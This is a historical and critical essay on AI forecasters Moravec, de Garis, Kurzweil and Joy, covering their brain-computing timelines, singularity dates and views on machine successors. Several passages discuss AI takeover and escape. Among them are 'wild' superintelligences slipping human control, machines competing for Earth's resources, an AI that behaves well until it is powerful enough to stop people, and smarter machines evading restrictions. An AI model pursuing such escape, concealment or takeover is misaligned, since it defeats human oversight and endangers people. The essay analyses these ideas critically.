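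Moravec said that his claim that computing power eventually leads to human-level ability would be in doubt if robots with computers as powerful as a whole brain still could not acquire particular human or animal skills. Researchers would then have to find out what brains have that computers lack. This is a reasonable test, but he set no time limit, so a believer can always answer that the programmers need a few more years.

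Moravec's account of which skills machines would acquire first is more useful than his dates. He compared human abilities to a landscape slowly being flooded by advances in computing. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People find theskills on the peaks easy only because they are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He expected machines to match all these abilities within another half century, or by about 2050.

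Moravec also predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, would do the training, and that the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. AI companies now train their models once and run many copies in much the same way. But those models learned to reason from text, without first going through his stages of lizard, mouse and monkey.

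### The 2021 dispute over brain-based timelines

Decades later, forecasters were still deriving dates from the brain's computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that used several such comparisons. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the controversy that followed, she gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

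Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach and used Moravec as his first example. In his imaginary dialogue, the Moravec of 1988 predicts human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers will by then perform 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time. Yudkowsky gave the real Moravec credit for the hardware forecast, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but thought the inference from hardware to AI was worthless.

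His reason was that the date depends on three quantities: the computing power available, how much researchers understand about intelligence, and how much computing power they need at any given level of understanding. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but nobody knew the other two. He compared the method to his own joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

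Yudkowsky also denied that a machine needs as much computing power as a brain. Neurons are slow, usually firing at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do in sequence with less work. He added that the brain uses something like half a million times more energy than physics requires. This is weaker evidence because it concerns the energy used per operation, not the number of operations thinking takes. But if he was right about the general point, people could build a human-level mind before hardware matched the brain's computing power if they knew enough, and could still fail long afterward if they didn't.

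Several readers replied that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. In *Mind Children*, he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach the necessary power before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it in 2030. The heading about human equivalence in forty years matches the second date. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after watching ten more years go by, but the 2030 date was already in the 1988 book.

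The critics were right about the book, but Moravec had once reasoned in the way Yudkowsky described. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected an array of cheap microcomputers to reach human equivalence by the mid-1980s. Around 1978, he said, he recalculated and decided it would take a supercomputer and another 20 years. By the time his 1998 paper came out, both predictions had failed or were about to.

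Correcting the date from 2010 to 2028 does not answer Yudkowsky's main objection, because two of the three quantities are still unknown. Moravec had only an indirect answer, that software had kept up with hardware in the fields he knew and that evolution had reached intelligence through small, useful steps. Others defended brain-based forecasts more modestly, arguing that computing power had changed far more than any other input to AI research. On that view, a forecaster who has to choose one quantity to follow should choose computing power and allow for a wide margin of error.

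### Why Moravec welcomed the successors

In a passage from *Mind Children*, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, Moravec openly described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought this would be good because he cared about what people pass on, which includes both genes and a growing body of knowledge and culture kept in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, this culture no longer needs human bodies to continue.

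So Moravec regarded intelligent machines as descendants. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he called them "mind children", "ourselves in more potent form". Parents do not usually see it as a disaster when their children outlive them and do better, and he thought people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He told Platt that they could survive an asteroid impact or a change in the Sun that would wipe out biological humanity. He also seemed bored with people as they were, and asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

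Moravec thought no one could stop the process, because every improvement in robots would benefit those who made and bought them. Vinge thought a ban would fail for the same reason. Moravec compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. When Platt asked about those who did not want this future, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. Platt found other scientists appalled. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific". Vinge said, as praise, that Moravec put the other technological optimists to shame.

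The comparison with children depends on the machines inheriting something that people value. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes Moravec's assurance that they will "share our goals and values". That may be true of the first robots, because people will design them to please their owners. But he expected later ones to evolve by competing for matter and energy in space, and such competition favours traits that help a machine survive, whether or not people value them. Moravec thought these machines would take an interest in their origins and might recreate human civilisation in a simulation. He gave little reason to expect this interest beyond people's own curiosity about the origins of life.

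Parents also normally get to live out their lives. Someone can be happy for humanity to have artificial heirs in the distant future and still object strongly to those heirs taking over during the lifetimes of people alive today.

### Pensions, built-in laws and exile

Moravec wanted people to have a comfortable retirement before machines succeeded them. He distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people would design to support and protect them, from "wild" ones that had escaped human control and would inherit the future. He described the arrangements for the tame ones in *The Age of Robots*.

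The immediate problem was that robots would produce almost everything, but people without jobs could not buy it. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Moravec proposed taxing the automated companies to fund a pension and gradually lowering the retirement age until everyone received the pension from birth. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, a US government automation expert, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

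People would reserve the vote for themselves to keep the companies paying. They would also build the law into the companies' motives. A company's planning system might be immensely clever, but much simpler modules would determine which outcomes it wanted, and lawmakers could require those modules to embody all of corporate law, including human rights. Such a company would have no wish to cheat, although people would need time to correct its creative readings of the rules. Vinge had rejected built-in rules because he thought they would make machines less competitive. That objection applies less to Moravec's version, since a company that wants to obey the law does not have to be restrained, and every legal competitor would have the same rules.

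Some companies would still go wrong, through accident or malice, so Moravec wanted "police" clauses requiring law-abiding companies to join in suppressing an outlaw, by force if necessary. Antitrust clauses would make any company that grew too large divide itself into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to individuals. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system seemed unstable. Moravec agreed, saying, "It is unstable." He said everything would depend on how people designed it, and that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

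Moravec also saw a danger in people who turned themselves into machines, because corporate law would not bind them and they could become extremely powerful. He would have let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including the pension and the vote, and leave the planet. In return they would get enough money to settle in space and complete freedom there.

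The plan is more detailed than anything Vinge offered, but it relies on voters, and Moravec himself explained why they might be unreliable. He expected companies to model their customers accurately enough to steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also voters, so a company could persuade them to lower its taxes without breaking the law, unless the law also forbade that kind of persuasion.

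The plan is also temporary. Companies would move dangerous research into space, and some would go bankrupt and leave superintelligent machines there with nobody in charge. The machines would multiply, compete and eventually want the Earth's resources. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long after that, though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

### De Garis and the artilect war

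Hugo de Garis thought that many people would rather fight than accept such an outcome. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), he had already predicted that brain-like computers would raise the main political issue of the twenty-first century. An "artilect", his abbreviation of "artificial intellect", is a machine with godlike intelligence. He published the book *The Artilect War* in 2005 and then summarised it in a paper of the same name, which he wrote while directing a project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural-network modules.

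In *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimated that the brain processes about 10^16 bits per second, based on 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and 10 bits per second per connection. He expected Moore's law to make it possible to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held object contains about 10^24 atoms, and if each could switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the object would process roughly 10^40 bits per second. This is 10^24 times his figure for the brain, and he took the ratio as proof that artilects would have mental abilities a trillion trillion times greater than people's. The calculation gives an upper range for switching speed in an imagined device but does not measure intelligence. De Garis himself noted that the supercomputers of the day were close to the brain's processing rate but nowhere near intelligent.

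De Garis divided humanity into two main camps. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, which they regard as the next step in evolution and almost as gods. "Terrans" oppose this because artilects might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. Since engineers would probably evolve artilects rather than design every part, nobody could predict how the artilects would behave. A smaller group, the "Cyborgs", want to turn themselves into artilects, but the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists.

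De Garis expected the argument to spread from specialists to the public as household robots became cleverer each year. Political parties would form around it, and then people would start murdering the heads of AI companies and burning down robot factories. The Terrans would know that they would lose once the first artilects existed, so they would plan to take over a world government and kill the Cosmists before then. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis put the war late in the twenty-first century and expected billions of deaths, or "gigadeath".

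De Garis estimated the number of deaths in an artilect war by extending a graph. It shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, with the artilect war as the fourth point. The arithmetic works in a way, since if deaths rose 75-fold between 1815 and 1945, the same growth over the next 130 years gives between 5 and 6 billion in 2075. But three wars that he picked himself are very little evidence for a trend, and the same curve implies about 650 million deaths for a major war in 2010. At most, the graph indicates how destructive a world war might be. It gives no reason to think that there will be one, or that it will be about AI.

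For that, de Garis relied on votes he held at the end of his talks. He asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe people out, and audiences usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. People who come to a lecture on artilects are an unusual sample, and voting for one side does not show that they would kill for it. De Garis also observed that most of them, like him, were torn between the two sides, which is a reason to expect compromise at least as much as war.

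De Garis's political predictions are also hard to reconcile. He thought rivalry between the United States and China would entrench Cosmism in both defence ministries, but he also expected a global government by the middle of the century. If Terrans controlled that government, they could close the laboratories by law, so they would have much less need for a massacre. The scenario also requires machines to become more intelligent gradually, over decades, while parties form and armies prepare. In a hard takeoff, the artilects would arrive before most people had chosen a side.

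De Garis was right to take the opposition seriously, which Moravec hardly did. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to other followers of these ideas, Finney (1997) noted how similar the two men's predicted futures were: the Cosmists escape into space and the Terrans keep the Earth. Moravec had offered that division as a peaceful settlement, but a consistent Terran would reject it because machines that leave can come back, and Moravec expected them to.

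De Garis asked philosophers to develop an "artilect ethics" that would consider the rights of both artilects and people, but he proposed no settlement of his own. In the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he described himself as both a Cosmist and a Terran, and he continued to build artificial brains. In 2000 he told the Discovery Channel that he would at least die peacefully in his bed, but that the war would probably destroy his grandchildren.

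## Ray Kurzweil: accelerating returns, 2029 and 2045

De Garis expected people who wanted to build godlike machines to go to war with people who did not. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that people would merge with their machines, which would make the two camps hard to tell apart. Kurzweil had spent decades building reading machines, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, conversing in text so well that judges could not tell it from a person, and that the singularity would come in about 2045. He has kept both dates. By the singularity he meant change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed".

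### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most forecasters underestimate future progress because they assume it will continue at its current rate. A short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so even people who know that technology is speeding up tend to expect the next few decades to resemble the last few years.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns begins with positive feedback. Engineers use the products of one stage to build the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers, so growth is exponential. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on them, so the growth rate itself increases. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth.

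Progress with any particular method follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limits. Kurzweil thought that engineers would then switch to a new method, or "paradigm", and that overall growth would continue. He described biological evolution in the same terms. The first cells took billions of years to evolve and Homo sapiens took only hundreds of thousands, after which technology began to change faster than genes could.

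His main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. For each one he plotted the calculating speed that $1,000 would buy, after inflation:

1910 to 1950: doubling every three years

1950 to 1966: doubling every two years

by 2001: doubling every year

The trend ran through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be just a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. The longer trend is a better reason to predict continued growth than Moore's law alone, because it had already continued through four changes of technology, but it does not guarantee that a sixth technology will be ready when the fifth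 reaches its limits.

Kurzweil also wrote a small mathematical model of the feedback:

speed per dollar = constant × knowledge of how to build computers

growth of knowledge = constant × speed per dollar × spending

If spending stays level, speed grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, speed grows double exponentially. (Kurzweil's written solution contains a slip, since its exponent rises only with the square of time, but the curve he fitted to the data has the right form.) The fitted curve is:

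log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

The model reproduces Kurzweil's doubling times reasonably well, but this does little to confirm it. A curve with three adjustable parameters can fit most gently bending lines, whatever caused the bend, and Kurzweil had no separate measure of knowledge to test the feedback against.

### Twenty thousand years in one century

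Kurzweil claimed that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. The figure comes out if each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This is too high, because the rate stays below that level until the last moment of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is:

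10 ÷ ln 2 × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil seems to have counted the same way when he said that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. With continuous growth it would take about 30 years.

Neither correction weakens the argument much, but its unit of measurement is a bigger problem. Anyone can check how many calculations per second a computer performs, but a "year of progress" depends on how often paradigm shifts occur, and somebody has to decide which inventions count as one. Kurzweil wrote that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than all of the nineteenth. A historian who gave more weight to railways, the telegraph and anaesthesia could disagree without getting any fact wrong.

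*Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book that criticises Kurzweil, objects that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice. It considers a later version of the claim, in which progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's law does not require infinite progress, because exponential growth, even double exponential growth, stays finite at every date. He said himself that the singularity involves no actual infinity.

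It is harder to dismiss the objection that exponential growth runs into limits, as when rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil answered that an evolutionary process draws on two almost unlimited resources, its own growing order and the variety of its surroundings, and that matter and energy would not become a constraint for a century or two. He may be right about what physics allows, but chip factories also need money, electricity and trained people, and a shortage of any of these could slow growth much earlier.

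### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Like Moravec, Kurzweil started from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied the number of neurons by the connections each one has and by the calculations each connection performs per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. Like the earlier forecasters, he was not worried about errors in his estimate. In his model, parity would come about nine years later if the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he thought, and 17 years later if it were a million times more powerful.

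In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil traces the 2029 date to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by then. His hardware dates varied more. In the 2001 essay, he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by around 2020, although his model gave 2023 for a $1,000 machine.

He also estimated when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. In 2001 he put the date at 2049, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he moved it to the mid-2040s. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), published in Scientific American, he gave 2055 and added that he might be off by a year or two.

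The date of the singularity depends on this milestone. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument from the 2005 book. By 2030 the world would spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computation, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's production would therefore amount to:

early 2030s: 10^17 for $1,000 × 10^9 = 10^26 calculations per second

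mid-2040s: 10^26 for $1,000 × 10^9 = 10^35 calculations per second

Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. He predicted that the computers built each year would match that total in the early 2030s and reach a billion times it in the mid-2040s. He chose the later date for the singularity because he did not think the computing power of the early 2030s would expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count.

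The choice of a billionfold excess as the threshold is the weakest step. AI Impacts saw no reason why a billionfold excess should transform the world when parity had not, and suggested that the figure might make sense as an upper bound, by which time something disruptive should already have happened. With the same data from Kurzweil, a lower threshold, such as a thousandfold excess, would put the singularity years earlier.

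AI Impacts also pointed out that Kurzweil compared the computers built in one year (a flow) with all existing brains (a stock), when he should have counted all the computers in use. The mistake is small. If production doubles every year, all the computers ever built have only about twice the power of the latest year's output, so correcting it moves the date by a year at most. Kurzweil also noted that machines are more accurate than people and can work at full capacity all the time, but those advantages alone do not make a machine better overall.

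The hardware figures also imply a doubling every five or six months, since going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings and Kurzweil allowed 12 to 15 years for them. His own 2001 curve is less steep. It reaches 10^17 in about 2026 and 10^26 in the late 2040s, with doubling times of eight to eleven months.

This arithmetic doesn't show when a computer will be able to think. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he planned to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would scan it in fine detail, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. He argued that they would finish in time because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. His favourite example was the researcher Lloyd Watts's working model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds.

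Kurzweil argued that the job was manageable because the brain's initial design is compact. Describing the connections in an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that specifies the initial design holds only about a billion, and much less once the repetition is removed. He put the design at about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. This estimate probably makes the brain look simpler than it is, because it leaves out the machinery of the living cell, without which a genome does nothing.

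AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil had shown only that understanding was growing fast in some sense. He had not expressed that growth in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so nobody could tell whether the software would be ready by 2029. More detailed scans do not necessarily bring more understanding, since a laboratory can double its data every year and still not know how a brain forms a plan.

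The 2001 essay also mentions a route that got less attention than copying the brain. Kurzweil expected computers built partly from neural networks to learn to read by the 2010s, and expected that people could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. The large language models of the 2020s came much closer to this than to a copied brain.

### Merging with machines

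Kurzweil thought the outcome would be good mainly because superintelligence would grow out of people instead of confronting them. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that engineers would be able to build nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, by about 2030. People would swallow or inject them and could order them to leave. Billions of nanobots could travel through the capillaries of the brain, first to scan it and later to add to it. They would create new connections between neurons and link neurons to artificial ones, and human memory might expand a trillionfold.

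Vinge had recommended intelligence amplification too, but could not convince himself that it was clearly safer than AI. Kurzweil was more confident. He thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity, which Vinge doubted, and would become intelligent enough to keep up with it. He also disagreed with Moravec, who wanted people to retire in favour of their mechanical children. Kurzweil held that the machines would continue human civilisation, which was already a "human-machine civilization". He expected the new intelligences to behave like "transcendent servants" towards people who refused to merge with them. Looking after these people would take only a trivial part of the machines' thinking.

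This continuity is open to doubt, and some of the best arguments against it are Kurzweil's own. In one of his thought experiments, someone scans his brain while he is asleep, builds an exact copy and then offers to dispose of the original. He would object, because the copy is somebody else. In another, surgeons replace his brain with artificial parts a little at a time. He would seem to be the same man at every stage, but the result is identical to making the copy and destroying the original. He also noted that the body constantly replaces its own particles. He never fully settled the question, though he came to regard a person as a pattern that persists through change. If that view is wrong, a gradual merger might preserve human culture while ending the lives of the people who took part.

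The merger also has to happen early enough. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, one reviewer of the 2005 book told Kurzweil that he was too conservative, because researchers would build AI well before nanotechnology allowed them to scan individual neurons. Kurzweil's own dates leave a similar gap, since he expects human-level AI by 2029 but the connection between brains and computers only in the 2030s. He also argued that a machine at human level would "necessarily soar past it", because computers are faster than brains and can copy what they learn. Machines would therefore be getting ahead for several years before merging could offer people any protection.

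It is also unclear whether merging would protect people afterwards. Kurzweil expected the biological part of human thought to stay the same size while the artificial part grew exponentially. If the artificial part had its own goals, the person attached to it might have almost no influence over the combined mind. Kurzweil warned that a government, an extremist group or one clever individual might use the nanobots in people's brains to monitor and even control their thoughts. A hostile AI could presumably do the same, and people without nanobots would be harder to reach.

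### Defensive technology and where it stops

In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil discussed the dangers in the order he expected them, starting with engineered viruses. He thought that nanobots in the bloodstream would provide a full defence against these viruses in the 2020s, but that self-replicating nanobots would be a greater threat than any virus.

Kurzweil calculated how fast self-replicating nanobots might destroy all life. He estimated that living things contain 10^45 carbon atoms and that one nanobot contains 10^6, so consuming everything would take 10^39 nanobots. A single nanobot would reach that number in about 130 doublings, or three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. (Living things actually contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 3 × 10^40 atoms, but the correction removes only 15 doublings, or 25 minutes.) Nanobots move slowly, however, and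 he thought they would need weeks to cross the globe. An attacker could let them spread thinly and unnoticed for several weeks before they multiplied. The final multiplication would then take about 90 minutes.

Kurzweil therefore wanted a defence in place before anyone could build such things. "Police" nanobots would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous ones, much like Drexler's active shields. Under another scheme, the "broadcast architecture", nanobots would carry no instructions for copying themselves and would have to request them from a secure central computer. To counter the more immediate danger from viruses, he asked the US Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year and wanted regulators to approve new treatments faster. He opposed giving up whole fields of research, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had seemed to propose, because he thought this would leave the knowledge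 with the least responsible people.

Kurzweil cited two cases as evidence that defenders can keep up. Computer viruses had done far less damage than people once feared, and scientists sequenced the SARS virus, he said, within 31 days of the 2003 outbreak. Both are fair examples of a fast response, but in both the defenders could recover from an early failure and were far more intelligent than what they were fighting.

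Kurzweil saw that the second of these conditions would fail for strong AI, his term for AI at human level and beyond. He expected strong AI to provide the final defence against hostile nanobots, and then to become a more serious danger itself. The broadcast architecture would be useless against it, because an intelligent machine could easily get around the restriction. He mentioned Yudkowsky's work on making AI friendly and called it useful for discussion, but thought that nobody could yet devise a strategy certain to give an AI human values. "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI," he wrote. He had relied on a more powerful technology to counter each earlier danger, but had none to counter strong AI.

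### Markets as protection against hostile AI

He proposed relying on a free market instead. He argued that if companies developed AI in many small steps, and customers could accept or reject each one, the technology would come to reflect what people value. By then it would also be part of their bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He thought secret government programmes would make matters worse by driving other research underground. He also advised people to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in their own societies, so that the machines would absorb these values, but he acknowledged that this advice was vague.

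The market argument has some merit. A company whose product cheats or injures its customers will usually lose them, and gradual development gives people a chance to notice faults while they are still minor. But the argument holds only if buyers can see the fault, are the ones harmed by it, and get another chance afterwards. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop would pass every market test. Buyers might also be happy with a machine that was dangerous to everyone else.

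Market acceptance is a form of trial and error, and Kurzweil had written a few pages earlier that people cannot rely on trial and error against dangers that could end humanity. He had also quoted Yudkowsky's warning that they must get self-improving AI right the first time.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalled that customers always wanted the most intelligent version of his company's speech-recognition software. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not even give away the one before that. Competitors who fell behind went out of business. He told the story to show why nobody would stop building more intelligent machines, but it also describes the kind of competition Vinge had feared, in which the market rewards capability and a company that holds a product back to check it risks losing business.

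In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin attacked the claim that AI will be "us" by asking which of us it would be. He expected the rich and powerful to get the technology first, and everyone else to get it later if allowed. He warned that the gap in intelligence between people could become wider than the gap between people and their pets, while those ahead kept all their competitive instincts. He pointed out that nuclear weapons are also built and controlled by "us", and nobody concludes that an open market should handle them. Kurzweil himself did not trust openness in every field. He had just joined Joy in arguing against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

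Hibbard also found a flaw in Kurzweil's pessimism about technical solutions. Kurzweil had argued that a greater intelligence will always get around restrictions designed by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that this is false if the designers build a machine that does not want to get around them. He proposed regulating AI and using machines that complied with the rules to help detect and eliminate those that did not. It is uncertain whether anyone can build a machine with reliable motives, and Hibbard admitted that it would be very difficult. But Kurzweil had said that defences against viruses and nanobots would be very difficult too, and had concluded that people should spend far more on them. He also wanted support for defences against strong AI to grow as the technology came closer, although he believed that no purely technical strategy would work.

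Kurzweil's conditions would probably be enough if AI improved slowly, brain implants arrived before machines got far ahead, and people noticed every serious fault while they could still correct it. But almost any reasonable policy might work in that case. If any of these assumptions is wrong, his plan depends on the machines turning out well for some other reason.

### What changed by 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both dates, the law of accelerating returns and the merger. A 2018 survey had found that AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2029, matching Kurzweil's date. It later moved to as early as 2026. Kurzweil noted that this put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

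Growth had slowed, however. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months. After inflation, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, while the curve in the 2001 essay implies an increase of about 220,000 times. At the slower rate, the 30 doublings between his hardware figures for the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would take 40 years. He still wrote that the world was on schedule for the singularity.

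Kurzweil could keep the 2045 date partly because he now described the event differently. In the 2005 argument, 2045 was when each year's new computers would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. In the new book, it is when people will have expanded their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud.

His treatment of hostile AI changed more. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) repeated the market argument but called it only "one hopeful argument", and he gave technical research a larger role in making AI safe. One project he found promising aims to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows, instead of what it thinks its users want to hear. He worried that countries racing to build superintelligence would neglect safety, and he welcomed the European Union's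 AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to prioritize safe development. Above all, he wanted people to improve their governments and social institutions.

Kurzweil found reassurance in the example of nuclear weapons. When he was young, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and it did not happen. The example is encouraging, but only people in a world that had escaped such a war could offer it. It also fits his market argument badly, because governments tightly controlled nuclear weapons and never left them to customers.

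He had also begun to question what human control would mean after the merger. He wrote that human thinking would be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, and asked where human decision-making would then be. In 2005 he had treated the merger as the reason people need not fear losing control. By 2024 he thought it made the distinction between people and AI too unstable to rely on, and concluded that the AI systems themselves had to be safe.

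## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies

Kurzweil's forecasts frightened Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had designed much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped develop the programming language Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of *Wired* for April 2000, Joy (2000) accepted the optimists' predictions about computing power and concluded that people should give up some kinds of research.

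The essay grew out of a chance meeting in autumn 1998. After a conference session, Joy was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure it understated the dangers.

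The passage that troubled Joy most describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complex that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the passage's other scenario, people keep control of the machines, but that control belongs to a small elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. Joy discovered on turning the page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning.

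Joy then read Moravec's *Robot*, which compares people facing superior robots in a free market to South America's marsupials, nearly all of which died out after northern mammals arrived. He took his worries to Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Moravec had told Platt the same thing.

### The same forecast, the opposite conclusion

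Joy's forecast of computing power was standard. In a May 2000 talk reported by The Harvard Crimson, he assumed that computers would keep doubling in power every 18 months until at least 2030. Thirty years at that rate gives the same millionfold increase that Moravec had called for. Joy wrote that this would be enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", so an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030. In an October 1999 talk, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he had given the date as 2029. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits in about 2010, but he changed his mind when a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. By the time of his interview in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he thought Moore's law might end around 2014, when computers would be about 650 times as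 powerful as in 2000. He still stood by everything in the essay.

Like the optimists, Joy had no separate estimate for software. He had struggled throughout his career to make programs reliable and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He took this as a sign that the future would go worse than people imagined. His difficulty with software is also a reason to expect intelligent machines later than the hardware forecast suggests, though a delay would not make them safer.

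Joy's argument covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Few organisations could build the worst weapons of the twentieth century, because they required rare materials, secret information or large facilities. Joy thought the new technologies would remove this protection because they depend mainly on knowledge, which anyone can copy. As biologists and engineers did more of their design work on computers, and computers became cheaper, individuals would be able to do what had once taken a state, without needing a factory. An engineered virus or a nanomachine can also make more of itself, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. Joy called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

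In the Salon interview *Killjoy* (2000), Joy gave more reasons why these technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Companies were developing them for profit, outside the military. Progress was so fast, and on so many fronts, that nobody could predict it in detail. And anyone who released something self-copying into the environment probably could not get it back.

Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. These figures are weak evidence. Leslie was considering the next five centuries, which Joy did not mention, and Kurzweil gave no period. Both figures are personal judgements, and neither shows how much of the risk comes from Joy's three technologies.

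The three technologies also didn't fit his argument equally well. Engineered diseases fit it best, since viruses already copy themselves and biologists already knew how to alter them. Nanotechnology fit less well, since nobody had built a self-copying nanomachine. Robots fit worst, because Joy's fears about them had little to do with malicious individuals. He feared that a robot species would displace people, as Moravec expected, or that people who moved their minds into machines would lose their humanity. Keeping dangerous tools away from individuals would not prevent either outcome.

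Joy was also inconsistent about whom he feared. He told Salon that he worried only about "crazy people" getting the technology, not about commercial companies. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that he was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture ending in unforeseen disaster. Secrecy might help against the first danger, but it would make the second worse, because outsiders could not check what a company was doing.

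### What Joy wanted people to give up

Joy considered two other responses before he proposed giving up research. Some people suggested colonising space quickly, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the same dangers might follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed active shields against dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield might act like an overactive immune system and attack the living world it was meant to protect. He thought shields against engineered diseases and robots would have similar problems, and that nobody could build them in time.

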